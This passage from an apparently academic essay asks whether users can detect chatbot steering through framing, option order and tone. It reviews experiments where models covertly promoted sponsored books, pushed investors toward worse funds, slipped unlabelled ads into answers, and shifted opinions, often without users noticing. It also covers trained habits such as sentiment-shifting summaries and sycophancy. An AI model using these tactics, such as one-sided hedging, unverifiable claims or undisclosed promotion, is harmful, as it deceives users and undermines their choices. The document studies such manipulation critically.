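Bovens, Schmidt and the others mostly had in mind a designer who arranges options for a reason. A watchful diner can ask what the canteen manager was trying to achieve. When a chatbot lists surgery first, the same question may have no answer, because the order may simply be a trained behavior.

Carroll and colleagues point out that a model could learn to manipulate people by imitating novels that contain manipulation, or by adopting an authoritative manner that leads raters to approve wrong answers. Zinke-Wehlmann summarizes a 2025 study by Krauß and colleagues in which language models built websites from neutral instructions. The sites consistently contained at least one deceptive design, such as an obscured way to opt out. Since nobody had asked for these designs, the study is evidence about trained behavior, but it covers web pages rather than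 conversation.

One could look for the intention in the model itself. Carroll and colleagues would say that a system intends a behavior if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behavior serves some objective. They add that researchers have not agreed on how to test for this. A patient certainly can't test for it by reading one reply.

A chatbot user also never sees the replies the chatbot could have given instead. A patient can undo some framing with arithmetic, for example by working out that if 80 of 100 people improve, 20 do not. But he can't tell whether another reply would have put physiotherapy first or described it more warmly.

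Finally, a chatbot's replies vary between users and when one user repeats a question. Schmidt's inference from a known type of nudge to a particular instance works best when instances of that type resemble each other. Ivanković and Engelen likewise require nudges in their register to take fairly stable forms, so that people can recognize them. But a chatbot might steer one patient toward surgery by listing it first and the next by praising their decisiveness.

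### Three ways to handle a missing intention

One option is to drop intention from the definition. Parmer defines nudges without it, and Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* gives a reason to do so. A website's design can serve a function even if no person or group intended the result, so its influence on visitors isn't accidental. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* extends this reasoning to generative AI. A chatbot's confident style has a function in this sense if it persisted through training because raters liked it. An influence would then be transparent if users can work out which feature is influencing them and in what direction.

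Carroll and colleagues warn that a definition of manipulation that doesn't require intention may be too broad. It could cover a system that does something harmful once while trying actions at random. This is a smaller problem for trained behavior, which is by definition a regular tendency. Dropping intention also doesn't excuse developers, since Carroll and colleagues hold designers responsible for the safety of their systems regardless of what the systems can be said to intend.

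A second option is to use the developer's published aims in place of the missing intention. Users could then compare replies with those aims, and auditors could report any mismatch. But published aims describe only what the developer wants, and many of the habits in question are side effects that the developer may not know about. A promise of balanced medical information would not help a patient discover that replies usually list surgery first, and might make the patient less suspicious. The aims would also leave out whatever a clinic had added in its own system prompt. At best, this option provides type transparency. It also lacks the political safeguards that Schmidt relies on, because voters can't remove a company. Ivanković (2019), in *The Liberal Politics of Behavioral Enhancement*, argues that the usual objections to government nudges should make people much more wary of influence by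 marketers, who don't have to keep it mild or respect people's preferences.

The third option is to call all such influences non-transparent by definition, because nobody can work out an intention that doesn't exist. This is cautious, but it puts "you deserve some relief!", which any reader can recognize as encouragement, in the same category as a slight preference for surgery that appears only across thousands of replies. It would also give developers no credit for making a habit easier to see.

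The first option is the most useful for deciding what users can detect. A user who notices that a reply leans toward surgery can correct for it without knowing whether anyone intended that. Any purpose behind the lean is a separate thing to find out, and it still matters for assigning blame.

### Four levels of detectability

Without the intention condition, one can sort influences by how much evidence a watchful person would need to detect the feature and its direction. The fourth level also covers the purpose, which may remain hidden even when the feature is obvious.

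| Level | Evidence needed | Back-pain example |
|---|---|---|
| From one reply | A careful reading | "You deserve some relief!" encourages the patient to act |
| By the user's own comparison | Replies to the same question asked again, or asked with a small change | Surgery comes first even when the patient's question names physiotherapy first |
| By outside audit | A count across many replies | The model puts surgery first in 70% of replies |
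| Only from the developer's records | System prompts, ratings, training data or internal tests | A clinic asked for the preference, or raters' taste produced it |

In a counterfactual comparison, the user changes one detail that should not affect the answer, such as the order in which the question names the treatments, and checks whether the answer shifts. If the user also changed the description of the pain, a different answer might be good medical advice.

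The stronger a model's tendency, the fewer replies a user needs to compare to detect it. Suppose a model puts surgery first in 70% of its replies, and a patient who asks ten times sees it first in seven. Ordering the treatments by coin toss would put surgery first at least seven times in ten about 17% of the time, so the patient has only weak evidence of a tendency. An auditor who found surgery first in 70 of 100 replies could practically rule out chance, because a coin toss would put it first at least that often less than once in 10,000 tries. If the model always put surgery first, ten replies would be plenty for the patient to detect the tendency.

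An audit can show that a model favors surgery in the order it lists options, but not whether the developer knew about this and left it unchanged. Outsiders may have trouble getting the records that would settle this. Carroll and colleagues observe that companies rarely let researchers study the effects of their recommender systems, the software that picks what people see on social media, because the findings could damage their reputations.

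## How often do people notice that a chatbot is steering them?

Hansen and Jespersen used their own judgment to decide which nudges people could see through. Several research teams have since had chatbots steer people toward a product or an opinion and measured how many went along, and some also asked people whether they had noticed. In the most detailed of these experiments, 61% of participants chose a product the chatbot was promoting, while only 22% said they had noticed any bias. In these studies, researchers nearly always told the model what to favor, so most of this evidence is about instructed steering rather than steering that a model learned in training.

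### An experiment with secretly sponsored books

Werner, Soraperra and colleagues published *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* in 2024. According to Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), early experiments used simple choices between two options or constrained laboratory settings, but they built a setting closer to a real shop.

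The researchers recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to pick one from a catalog of 5,495 real titles. Participants expected to receive the book they picked, but they got its price in cash instead because of a logistical problem that the researchers discovered only after collecting the data. Three quarters of the participants used AI assistants at least a few times a week.

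The system showed books and secretly marked one in five, chosen at random, as "sponsored". Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse on average than the others, and someone who ignored all promotion would pick one about 20% of the time.

Participants were split into five groups. One group used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top. The other four talked to a chatbot that showed books in a swipeable row. The chatbot ran on one of five leading models of early 2026 (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 or Alibaba's Qwen3 235b). In the chat-placement group, the sponsored book came first in the row but kept its neutral catalog description. In the active-persuasion group, the model wrote the descriptions and was instructed to steer people toward the sponsored book. Another group used the same persuasive chatbot but were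 warned that it would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted product.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Said they noticed bias | Share of the books they named that were sponsored | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Active persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
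| Active persuasion with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |

In the fifth group, whose chatbot had instructions to be subtle, 40.7% chose a sponsored book and detection accuracy was 9.5%.

Position alone had little effect. The result for search is indistinguishable from chance, and the result for chat placement is above chance but not reliably higher than the one for search. The model's writing made the difference, and the five models did about equally well at it.

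### How the researchers scored detection

After picking a book, participants answered a survey. One question near the end was, "Did you notice any bias in the AI shopping assistant recommendations?" For the search group, the question was about the search interface's recommendations instead. Participants who said yes saw a list of every book the system had recommended to them and ticked the ones they thought the system had favored.

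Detection accuracy is the proportion of a person's ticked books that were sponsored. Someone who ticked two books, one of them sponsored, scored 50%, and anyone who had answered no scored zero. The 17.9% for active persuasion is therefore an average score, not the share of people who noticed the chatbot's steering. It equals the share who noticed something (22.3%) multiplied by the average accuracy of their answers (80.1%).

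Nearly four in five participants in the active-persuasion group said they had noticed no bias. Those who did notice it could usually say which books the chatbot was promoting.

In the search group, by contrast, only 24.4% of the books ticked by people who reported bias were sponsored, hardly better than random ticking would achieve. These people may have been reacting to something else, such as a run of bestsellers, or guessing. Roughly one person in ten seems willing to report bias without being able to locate it, and some of the 22.3% in the active-persuasion group may have been doing the same. Every group saw some kind of promotion, so the experiment can't show how many people would report bias when there was none.

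The figures do allow a minimum estimate of unnoticed influence. At least 38.9% of the active-persuasion group chose a sponsored book and reported no bias, even if everyone who noticed bias also chose one. If the people who noticed no bias had picked at random, that figure would have been about 16%.

### What the label and the warning changed

Labels and a warning lowered the share choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, but this could be chance, since the researchers' range for the true difference runs from a drop of about 15 points to a rise of about 4. The labels may have helped somewhat, but they fell far short of bringing the share back to 20%. This comparison is also weaker than the others because the researchers ran the labeled group three weeks after the unlabeled one.

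More oddly, 60% of the people who had read the warning and seen the labels said they noticed no bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the labels but didn't connect them to the way the chatbot talked. The survey's wording may also explain the result, since people may not think of a clearly marked advertisement as bias, just as newspaper readers wouldn't call one biased reporting. If so, the 35.1% score understates how many people knew the chatbot was steering them.

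Another measurement favors the researchers' explanation. Participants decided twice whether to swap their book for a dollar, once before and once after the researchers revealed the experiment's purpose and which books were sponsored. After the revelation, the share keeping the book fell by 5.2 percentage points in the active-persuasion group, 5.0 in the labeled group, and only 1.2 in the search group. If people had already learned what they needed to know from the labels, the revelation should have changed fewer minds in the labeled group. However, participants also learned from the revelation that they had taken part in a study of manipulation, which could have annoyed them in a way no label would.

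Even then, most people who had kept their book still kept it. They evidently didn't dislike the books they had been steered toward, which is one reason they may have seen nothing to complain about.

### How the models steered

Salvi and colleagues also classified the persuasive strategies in the descriptions the models wrote. They had three other AI models label every description and counted a strategy only if all three agreed. They then compared the descriptions of sponsored books with the rest.

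The models used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books. They tied the sponsored book to the reader's stated tastes 65 points more often, made impressive claims that nobody could check from the catalog 43 points more often, and cited its popularity 33 points more often. Demonstrably false claims were rare, with a difference of 3 points. The models added caveats and warnings to the competing books 55 points more often and gave them flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

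How the models treated the competing books seems to have mattered most. Conversations in which a model hedged only about the unsponsored books were 20.9 points more likely to end with a sponsored choice than those in which it hedged equally about all the books, other strategies being equal. The difference was 18.9 points for flat descriptions and 11.8 points for personal appeals. Praise showed no such association, probably because almost every conversation contained it. These are correlations, since the models adapted their strategies to each user. An undecided reader, for example, might prompt more caveats about the alternatives and also be more willing to take advice.

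This may partly explain why so few people noticed. Readers can spot gushing praise in a single description, but to notice a lack of enthusiasm they have to compare several and ask why four of them are so dull. This explanation is a guess, because the experiment didn't test which strategies people spotted.

Some of this steering went beyond nudging. Inventing an award, or making a claim about a book's reputation that the catalog doesn't support, changes the content of a description and not just its presentation. The 61.2% figure therefore covers all of the model's verbal persuasion, including framing, tone, order and hedging.

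### Advice that leaves people worse off

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) designed a choice that has a right answer, unlike the choice between sponsored and unsponsored novels. Each investor decided how much to put into an index fund in each of six periods, and then chose between two funds that tracked the same fictional index and differed only in their fees.

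Fund A took 2 units out of every payment and 9% of the final value, while Fund B took 6 units and 3%. If an investor pays in x units each time, the result is proportional to 0.91 × (x − 2) with A and to 0.97 × (x − 6) with B, so which fund is better depends on the size of the payment, whatever the market does. A is better for a payment of 40 (34.6 versus 33.0), B is better for a payment of 100 (91.2 versus 89.2), and the two break even at about 67. Few people would see this at a glance, and only 63.7% of investors without advice chose the better fund.

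Other investors had to consult a chatbot that ran on GPT-5 mini. The researchers told it to promote one of the two funds, chosen at random. When it promoted the better fund, 87.2% of investors chose correctly, compared with only 34.4% when it promoted the worse one. The model could compare the fees correctly, since it had picked the right fund in 99% of a thousand test cases where the researchers simply asked for the better one.

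In a variant of the experiment, investors learned that the chatbot came from their bank and that the bank would earn a bonus depending on which fund they chose. The disclosure made no measurable difference to their choices. When the chatbot promoted the better fund, 90.0% chose correctly, and when it promoted the worse one, 35.2% did. Human advisers who worked for a commission and had no financial training influenced investors less in both directions, with 80.1% and 48.8% choosing correctly.

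The bank's customers had something like Bovens's type transparency. They knew that their adviser had a financial interest, but not which fund it favored, so they couldn't tell whether the advice was good or bad. The survey asked investors how confident they were in their choice, how much the advice had influenced them and how satisfied they were with it. Their answers can't show how many people noticed the steering, because an investor could agree that "the chatbot recommended Fund B, and I followed it" without suspecting that anyone had told it to recommend that fund.

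### Advertisements inside the answers

*You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) describes a smaller experiment, at the University of Michigan, in which 179 people did everyday tasks with one of three chatbots. One was ordinary, one put ads in its answers without saying so, and one labeled its sponsored suggestions. For example, someone who asked for a diet and exercise plan might also get a recommendation for a particular calorie-counting app. Participants didn't know the study was about advertising.

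Half of the participants who received "sponsored and disclosed ads" said they hadn't noticed any advertising language. Tang and Shin's phrase could mean only the labeled group or both groups that saw ads. If it means only the labeled group, the result is close to the 60% in the bookshop who saw labels and reported no bias, but if it covers both groups, well over half of the labeled group may have noticed the advertising language.

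The advertisements made the chatbot 3% to 4% worse on many tasks, but many participants preferred its answers and described them as friendlier and more helpful. Judging a chatbot by how helpful it feels would therefore not reveal this kind of steering, and users might even mistake the promotion for good service.

### Conversations that change opinions

In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues asked 616 people in Britain to rate, on a scale from 0 to 10, whether feminism has not gone far enough or has gone too far. Most then talked aloud for about ten minutes with GPT-4o, a since-retired OpenAI model, while the rest recorded their own thoughts without an AI. Everyone then gave a second rating.

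For some participants, the researchers told the model to maintain that feminism has not gone far enough, and for others, that it has gone too far. They did not tell it to persuade anyone. Compared with participants who had no conversation, those who heard the first view moved 0.96 points toward it, and those who heard the second moved 0.38 points toward it.

Afterwards, participants rated how persuasive the conversation had been. These ratings didn't differ between the groups, although the actual changes of opinion did. Participants rated conversations 1.7 points more persuasive when the model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered them and avoided open disagreement, but sycophancy wasn't associated with changes of opinion. About nine in ten conversations were sycophantic, so there were few others to compare them with. Still, the pattern fits the earlier point that people are poor at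 judging how an influence affects them.

Participants were not asked whether the model had seemed biased. The closest question was whether the AI had supported or opposed their view. Of those who talked to it, 63% said it had supported their view and 18% said it had opposed it. These answers are weak evidence of whether people noticed bias, because many participants really did agree with the model, and people can recognize that a speaker disagrees with them without concluding that the speaker is biased.

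Writing assistants, which suggest words as someone writes, could influence people even less noticeably. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues report the latest published experiments on them in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026). The researchers gave the assistant its bias, so this too is instructed steering. Frantzi and colleagues cite the work as evidence that such assistants change users' attitudes without their awareness. This may be because people have less reason to look for slant in sentences they have accepted as their own than in what a chatbot tells them.

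### From instructed steering to trained habits

One group in the voice study talked to a model that the researchers had not assigned a position, and these participants still moved 0.37 points toward "not far enough". Frantzi and colleagues take this as a sign that the model acquired a leaning in training. They also found that the model argued the "not far enough" side more directly and with more evidence, and that it hedged and changed the subject more when told to argue the other side.

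The result is suggestive, but there are other possible explanations. The comparison group didn't talk to anybody, so part of the change could come from having any conversation, whether with a model or a well-informed friend. Frantzi and colleagues note that there may be fewer widely accepted arguments for "too far", and that people may feel social pressure to give the progressive answer. Nobody asked these participants about bias, so the study doesn't show whether they could have detected the leaning.

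The bookshop experiment could not have revealed a habit the model learned in training, such as favoring famous novels over obscure ones. Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random, so famous novels were equally common among the sponsored books and the others, and the model's preference would cancel out of the results. This random selection also makes the experiment a clean test of instructed steering.

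People who follow advice on spotting paid promotion can miss trained habits for a similar reason. Tang and Shin recommend being suspicious when a chatbot mentions a new or little-known product, because models learn about popular brands from their training text. This advice is sensible for advertising, but someone who follows it will overlook a model's trained preference for popular brands.

People might notice trained habits either more or less often than instructed steering. The persuasive bookseller praised one book in five at length and gave the other four brief, lukewarm entries, yet most participants noticed nothing. A slight trained preference would create much less contrast, though it would probably sway fewer people too. But participants used the bookseller only once, for a few minutes. Someone who uses the same chatbot every day has months to learn its habits, at least those that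 look the same each time.

### Not noticing and not being able to notice

The figures on noticing also depend on how and when the researchers asked. A question about bias can prompt people to report it, as the search group's answers suggest, but it can also discourage them from doing so. Participants in the bookshop survey answered the question after rating their satisfaction with the assistant and their confidence in the book. Some may have been reluctant to say that the assistant had misled them when they had just said they were happy with both. Others may have briefly suspected it while shopping and forgotten by the end.

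Even a perfect survey would show only what people happened to notice. Bovens asked whether a watchful person could identify a nudge, and these participants had little reason to be watchful. The bookshop task took about 11 minutes, the book they chose cost at most ten dollars, and nobody paid them for noticing that the chatbot was steering them. A patient deciding about surgery might read far more carefully, although a patient in pain might also be more willing to trust anything that sounds helpful.

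There is some evidence that people could detect the bookseller's steering. Participants in the active-persuasion group who noticed bias identified the promoted books with 80% accuracy, so the descriptions must have contained enough clues for at least some readers. These participants may have been unusually perceptive, and the others might have done worse even if told to look for bias. To find out, researchers would have to warn people that the chatbot may favor something, without saying what, and pay them for naming it correctly.

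They would also have to let people compare answers, as ordinary chatbot users can. The bookshop never showed the same book twice in a session, so a suspicious participant couldn't repeat a request to check whether its description had changed from dull to glowing.

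## Can users see through framing and the order of options?

The persuasive bookseller used framing, tone, order and hedging together, so its success doesn't show which of them customers failed to notice. Psychologists understand framing best, because they have studied it in isolation for more than forty years. They know much less about how people choose from a list a chatbot has arranged.

### The disease problem

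In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine an outbreak that would kill 600 people unless the government acted. One group chose between two programs. The first would save 200 people, and the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The first program was chosen by 72% of this group. Another group read about the same programs in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first program, although saving 200 of the 600 people is the same outcome as losing 400.

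Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, which the wording sets. When the options describe people being "saved", readers treat all 600 as already lost, so 200 survivors are a gain, and most people would rather secure a gain than gamble with it. When the options describe how many will "die", readers start with everyone alive, so 400 deaths are a loss, and people will gamble to avoid a loss. Hansen and Jespersen attribute the effect to emotional associations that the wording triggers automatically.

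Koralus (2025) argues in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* that systematic framing effects are hard to find and that many choices stay about the same however they are worded. He notes that experienced traders are less prone to the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more because one owns it. He also cites a 2022 analysis that, after correcting for journals' preference for positive results, found no remaining evidence that nudges work. The back-pain replies therefore illustrate how framing could work, but only an experiment could show how many patients they would sway.

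### Rewriting the back-pain reply

Here are the invented figures for the two treatments in both wordings:

| | Gain wording | Loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery: pain after a year | 80 of 100 have less pain | 20 of 100 have no less pain |
| Surgery: safety | 95 of 100 avoid a serious complication | 5 of 100 suffer a serious complication |
| Physiotherapy: pain after a year | 60 of 100 have less pain | 40 of 100 have no less pain |

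The reply that leaned toward surgery took the surgery figures from the gain column and the physiotherapy figure from the loss column. A patient who tries to compare "80 have less pain" with "40 have no less pain" will find that the numbers measure different things, which is a clue to the framing. The patient can undo it by subtracting 40 from 100 and comparing 80 with 60.

Using figures from only one column still isn't neutral, though it looks fairer. The gain column shows that surgery helps a third more patients than physiotherapy, while the loss column shows that physiotherapy fails twice as often as surgery. Both describe the same difference of 20 patients in 100, but the second sounds more alarming. The loss column also gives the number of people who suffer a "serious complication", which may frighten patients away from surgery. A reply that gives both the gain and loss figures for each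 treatment leaves the patient with the least framing to correct for.

Using subtraction to convert a gain into the equivalent loss may not remove the first impression, but more information might help. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), students made risky choices and could open cards containing more information. When they had opened one card or none, their choices differed by 19 percentage points between gain and loss wordings. When they had opened more, there was no clear difference. But the students decided for themselves how many cards to open, so those who opened several may already have been more careful. Each topic also appeared in only one wording, so differences between topics could explain part of the gap.

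### When the missing material is not in the reply

Subtraction works because every patient in the example either has less pain or doesn't, but it can't reveal other kinds of facts. If a reply includes only the fact that 80 of 100 surgical patients have less pain, a patient can't calculate from it that 5 of the 100 suffer a serious complication. A patient who knows that operations carry risks may notice that complications are missing and ask about them, but is less likely to ask about a third treatment that the reply leaves out.

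Selective emphasis lies between rewording and omission. A reply might describe a treatment's pain relief in four sentences and its complications in half a sentence. The patient can see the imbalance but can't tell whether it reflects the evidence, because a treatment with large benefits and small risks would warrant a similar description.

The shopping experiment reported in ProMarket involved both how products were described and which were left out. Zac and Gal gave 265 people 15 euros each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. Some used ordinary search, some ChatGPT or Gemini, and some a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them toward more expensive products. People who used a chatbot spent more than those who searched, and the instructed version raised spending by more than one euro on average. Amazon's user ratings showed no meaningful difference in the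 quality of what people bought.

Zac and Gal attribute this partly to the instructed chatbot's slightly warmer, more positive language and partly to which products people saw. Amazon's search tends to put best sellers first, while the chatbots favored established brands, which often cost more. The chatbots did this without being told to, so the preference probably comes from training. A shopper can disregard a sentence like "why not invest just a bit more", but has no such cue when the chatbot never shows the cheaper shirt. Zac and Gal report that users did not detect manipulation, though their article gives no detection rates and does not separate the influence of wording from that of product selection.

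Summaries of customer reviews can similarly hide how their content was selected. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that Amazon's AI summaries give too much weight to fake reviews. The summaries pick out themes that many reviews share, and fake reviews resemble one another more than real ones do. A shopper who reads that "customers praise the battery" can't tell which customers did.

### How often models change the framing of their source

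Summaries are useful for studying trained framing because researchers can compare each one with its source. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, had language models summarize 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from NPR and CNN. They did not tell the models to slant anything. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labeled each source and summary positive, neutral or negative, and the two labels differed 26.42% of the time on average.

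The rate varied widely between models. Three of the first four models Alessa and colleagues tested changed the label of 14.5% to 16% of the reviews, and the fourth, Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini, changed 34.5%. They later added two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B, which changed the label of about 27% of the reviews and more than 40% of the interviews. All of these models are old or small by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages may not hold for the chatbots most people now use.

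Some of the changes may be labeling errors. In a check on 500 reviews, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the reviewers' own star ratings 92% of the time. If it mislabeled 8% of texts at random, a source and a faithful summary would get different labels about 15% of the time, which is roughly the rate for the better models. Labeling errors probably account for fewer changes than that, because star ratings don't always match what people write and the labeler would often make the same mistake on a review and its summary. Even so, the lower rates are weak evidence of distortion.

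The preprint *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* includes an example of a debatable label. A customer liked a Samsung tablet's apps, speed and weight and wrote "I still really enjoy it most of the time", but was returning it because 8 GB of storage wasn't enough. The model's summary mentioned the apps, listed the faults and ended with the return. GPT-4o-mini labeled the review neutral and the summary negative. The summary left out some of the praise, but it would not have misled a shopper who wanted to know whether the customer was satisfied. One of the paper's peer reviewers objected that summarizing always involves choosing what to stress, and that without human summaries for comparison nobody can tell whether the models do it worse. Alessa and colleagues agreed that their study doesn't settle this, but replied that people could never write summaries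 on the scale at which companies now use models.

The models also favored whatever came first in the source. In the published paper, 10.12% of summaries resembled the first third of the source noticeably more than the middle third. If a long review opens with praise and reaches its complaints halfway down, its summary could therefore be too favorable even if every statement in it is true. The researchers chose the cut-off for "noticeably" as a rule of thumb, so the exact percentage means little.

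### Do readers' choices shift?

In UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 participants read either an original product review, which was neutral or negative, or a model's summary that had turned it positive. They then said whether they would buy the product, such as a headset or radio. Those who read summaries said they would buy in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals, and would pay 4.5% more for the same product.

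The university's article opens by saying that customers are 32% more likely to buy after reading a chatbot's summary. This is misleading, partly because the gap is 32 percentage points, not 32%, and also because the researchers deliberately picked summaries with extreme changes. In the preprint's breakdown of the first four models, only about 4% of review summaries turned a neutral or negative review positive. If each of those raised purchases by 32 points and all other summaries had no effect, the average increase would be about 1.3 points. Changes from positive to neutral, which would presumably put buyers off, were more common in all four models. The experiment shows that a summary that reverses a review can strongly influence its reader, but not that summaries increase sales in general.

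The study also measured buying rather than whether people noticed the change in tone. Someone who reads only the summary is unlikely to notice that its tone has changed, but a shopper, unlike the patient with back pain, can often check the original reviews.

### The user's own wording

A chatbot can also adopt the framing of a user's question. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) gave models pairs of high-stakes decisions that presented the same probability as a gain or as a loss. In 32% of 6,644 pairs, the model's recommendation changed between "yes", "uncertain" and "no". About nine in ten of those changes were a single step toward caution under the loss wording, most often from "uncertain" to "no". A patient who asks about an operation with a 20% failure rate may therefore get more discouraging advice than one who asks about an 80% success rate, and may take that advice as independent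 confirmation of their fears.

Gain and loss wording doesn't affect all models equally. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* cites 2026 work by Ge and colleagues, who found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were largely insensitive to it. In the paper's own tests, two models still had gaps of 28 to 66 points after reading extra information.

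Human raters in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* scored 140 of the pairs without knowing which wording had prompted which reply. They also perceived differences in how risky the option sounded and how firmly the reply gave directions, so the shift is visible to someone who has both replies. An ordinary user sees only one, but can get the other by asking again with the same figure framed the opposite way.

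### Which kind of nudge is framing?

Hansen and Jespersen classify a doctor's framing as a non-transparent type 2 nudge, and Hansen (2013) calls the doctor who uses behavioral techniques the "classic example of nontransparent manipulation". A chatbot's framing belongs in the same category whenever the user is weighing options, as the patient with back pain is.

This placement of equivalent wordings follows from the definition, which depends on what people can reasonably be expected to work out. Few patients will convert every percentage into its opposite while worrying about their backs. The placement may still look too harsh, because the reply contains everything the patient needs, and a watchful person could detect the framing from one reply, which is the easiest of the four levels of detectability. The obstacle is the attention this takes, so a developer could remove most of it by training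 the model to give both figures.

Emphasis belongs in the same category, as does omission to the extent that it counts as nudging, and both are harder to detect. The patient can detect some cases at the second level, the user's own comparison, by asking for the drawbacks of each treatment, repeating the question or looking up a source. If the model leaves out the same treatment every time, his comparisons will all have the same gap. Finding it would take an outside audit that compares the replies with the medical evidence.

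### Why first place might matter

The first item on a list may benefit because people pay more attention to it, or because they stop reading once they find something acceptable. It can also act as an anchor against which people judge later options. A patient who reads about surgery first may judge physiotherapy by whether it works as quickly, while one who reads about physiotherapy first may ask whether surgery is worth the added risk. People may also assume the first item is recommended, and Levy would count choosing it on that basis as a response to a reason.

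The pattern could differ in speech, because someone listening to a voice assistant can't look back up the list, so the last item may be the freshest in memory. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022), a survey of research on conversational search, cites work suggesting that listeners may favor the first and last results read out, depending on what they are looking for. *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making* (Pilli and Nallur, 2025) describes a more recent study of biases in spoken search as largely theoretical.

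### Small effects on people, large ones on machines

There is little evidence on how order affects people who choose from a chatbot's list, and the effects found are small. In the bookshop experiment, merely putting a sponsored book first raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book to about 7 percentage points above chance. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) included a human comparison group in shopping choices designed mainly for AI agents. Changing the order of the options shifted people's choices by 4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

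That result doesn't show that order is harmless, because the sample was evidently too small to detect modest effects. In the same group, a lower price shifted choices by 9.4 points, and this wasn't significant either, although shoppers clearly care about price. An experiment would need about 2,400 people for each order to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 54%. A shift of that size could matter a great deal to a hotel that millions of chatbot users see in second place, even if it hardly matters to any one shopper.

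Pilli and Nallur ran nearly the right kind of experiment, in which a chatbot presented options to 756 people. They tested status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are, and reproduced earlier results in two of three scenarios when the preceding conversation was simple. A more demanding conversation shifted the results further toward the bias, but the bias was significant in only one case. Labeling an option as the existing arrangement gives people a reason to keep it that its position alone does not, so these results can't show whether the order of options affects choices.

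Studies of AI agents report much larger effects of order, but these results don't show how people read a list. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an AI shopping agent picked the first of two products in 56.3% of nearly 15,000 trials, and in about 65% when little else distinguished them. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* found that some agents chose almost mechanically by position, and contrasted this with the modest effects usually seen in people.

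In simulations, Zac and Gal found that a few established brands dominated the top places in chatbots' recommendations. Even a weak effect of being listed first would then repeatedly help the same companies.

### Which kind of nudge is order?

Users can see the order of a list, and most people know that being first is an advantage. A patient who reads about surgery first can therefore guess that the order favors surgery, but he can't see why it came first. If he asked, the chatbot would generate an explanation that he couldn't check against the actual cause.

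By Hansen and Jespersen's definition, an unexplained order is therefore non-transparent, and its type depends on whether the user compares the options. Without the intention requirement, the order in a particular reply becomes transparent, since one careful reading is enough to detect it and correct for it. The patient can, for example, read the list from the bottom up. Detecting a habit of putting surgery first, however, takes repeated questions or an audit.

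Stating the rule behind an order can make the order transparent even by the stricter definition. If a chatbot lists five hotels under the words "cheapest first", a traveler knows the purpose of the order and how the chatbot produced it, and can check the prices. If the traveler then compares the hotels, the list changes from the kind of nudge Hansen and Jespersen object to most into the kind they object to least. Labeling the patient's options "least invasive first" would do the same, because the patient needs no medical training to see that exercises are less invasive than an operation.

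The ordering rule has to be one the reader can check. "Most relevant first" doesn't qualify, because it could describe any order. Koralus also warns designers who try to be even-handed that a form asking people both whether they accept a pension plan and whether they reject it still has to ask one question first, which could tilt the answers.

Users also can't tell from a rule about order whether any options were left out. The five hotels may be sorted correctly by price while the cheapest hotel near the station is missing, and the traveler who checks the prices will find nothing wrong.

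## Can users see through a chatbot's tone?

The stance in a chatbot's tone is harder for users to see through than the style. Anyone can tell that "you deserve some relief!" is friendly, without doing subtraction or looking for a missing treatment, which makes tone seem the easiest of the four features to detect. The sentence's warmth can influence a patient, and so can the way it takes his side by treating his impatience as a good reason to act. Warmth is part of a reply's style, which can also be informal or neutral. Taking his side is part of the reply's stance toward the user, which can be affirming or challenging. In the largest experiment to vary both, stance changed people's judgments and style did not.

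### Separating style from stance

Suppose the patient with back pain adds that he is leaning toward surgery. A chatbot could open its reply in any of these ways:

| | Warm style | Neutral style |
|---|---|---|
| Affirming stance | "I'm so glad you're finally doing this for yourself!" | "A preference for surgery is reasonable after eight months of symptoms." |
| Challenging stance | "You must be worn out, and I'd hate to see you rush into this." | "Eight months of symptoms do not in themselves favor surgery." |

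Style can influence the patient through his mood or his trust in the chatbot. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, found that a complimentary manner made a chatbot feel more like a real conversation partner, which raised trust. A patient who trusts the chatbot more may give more weight to the rest of its reply.

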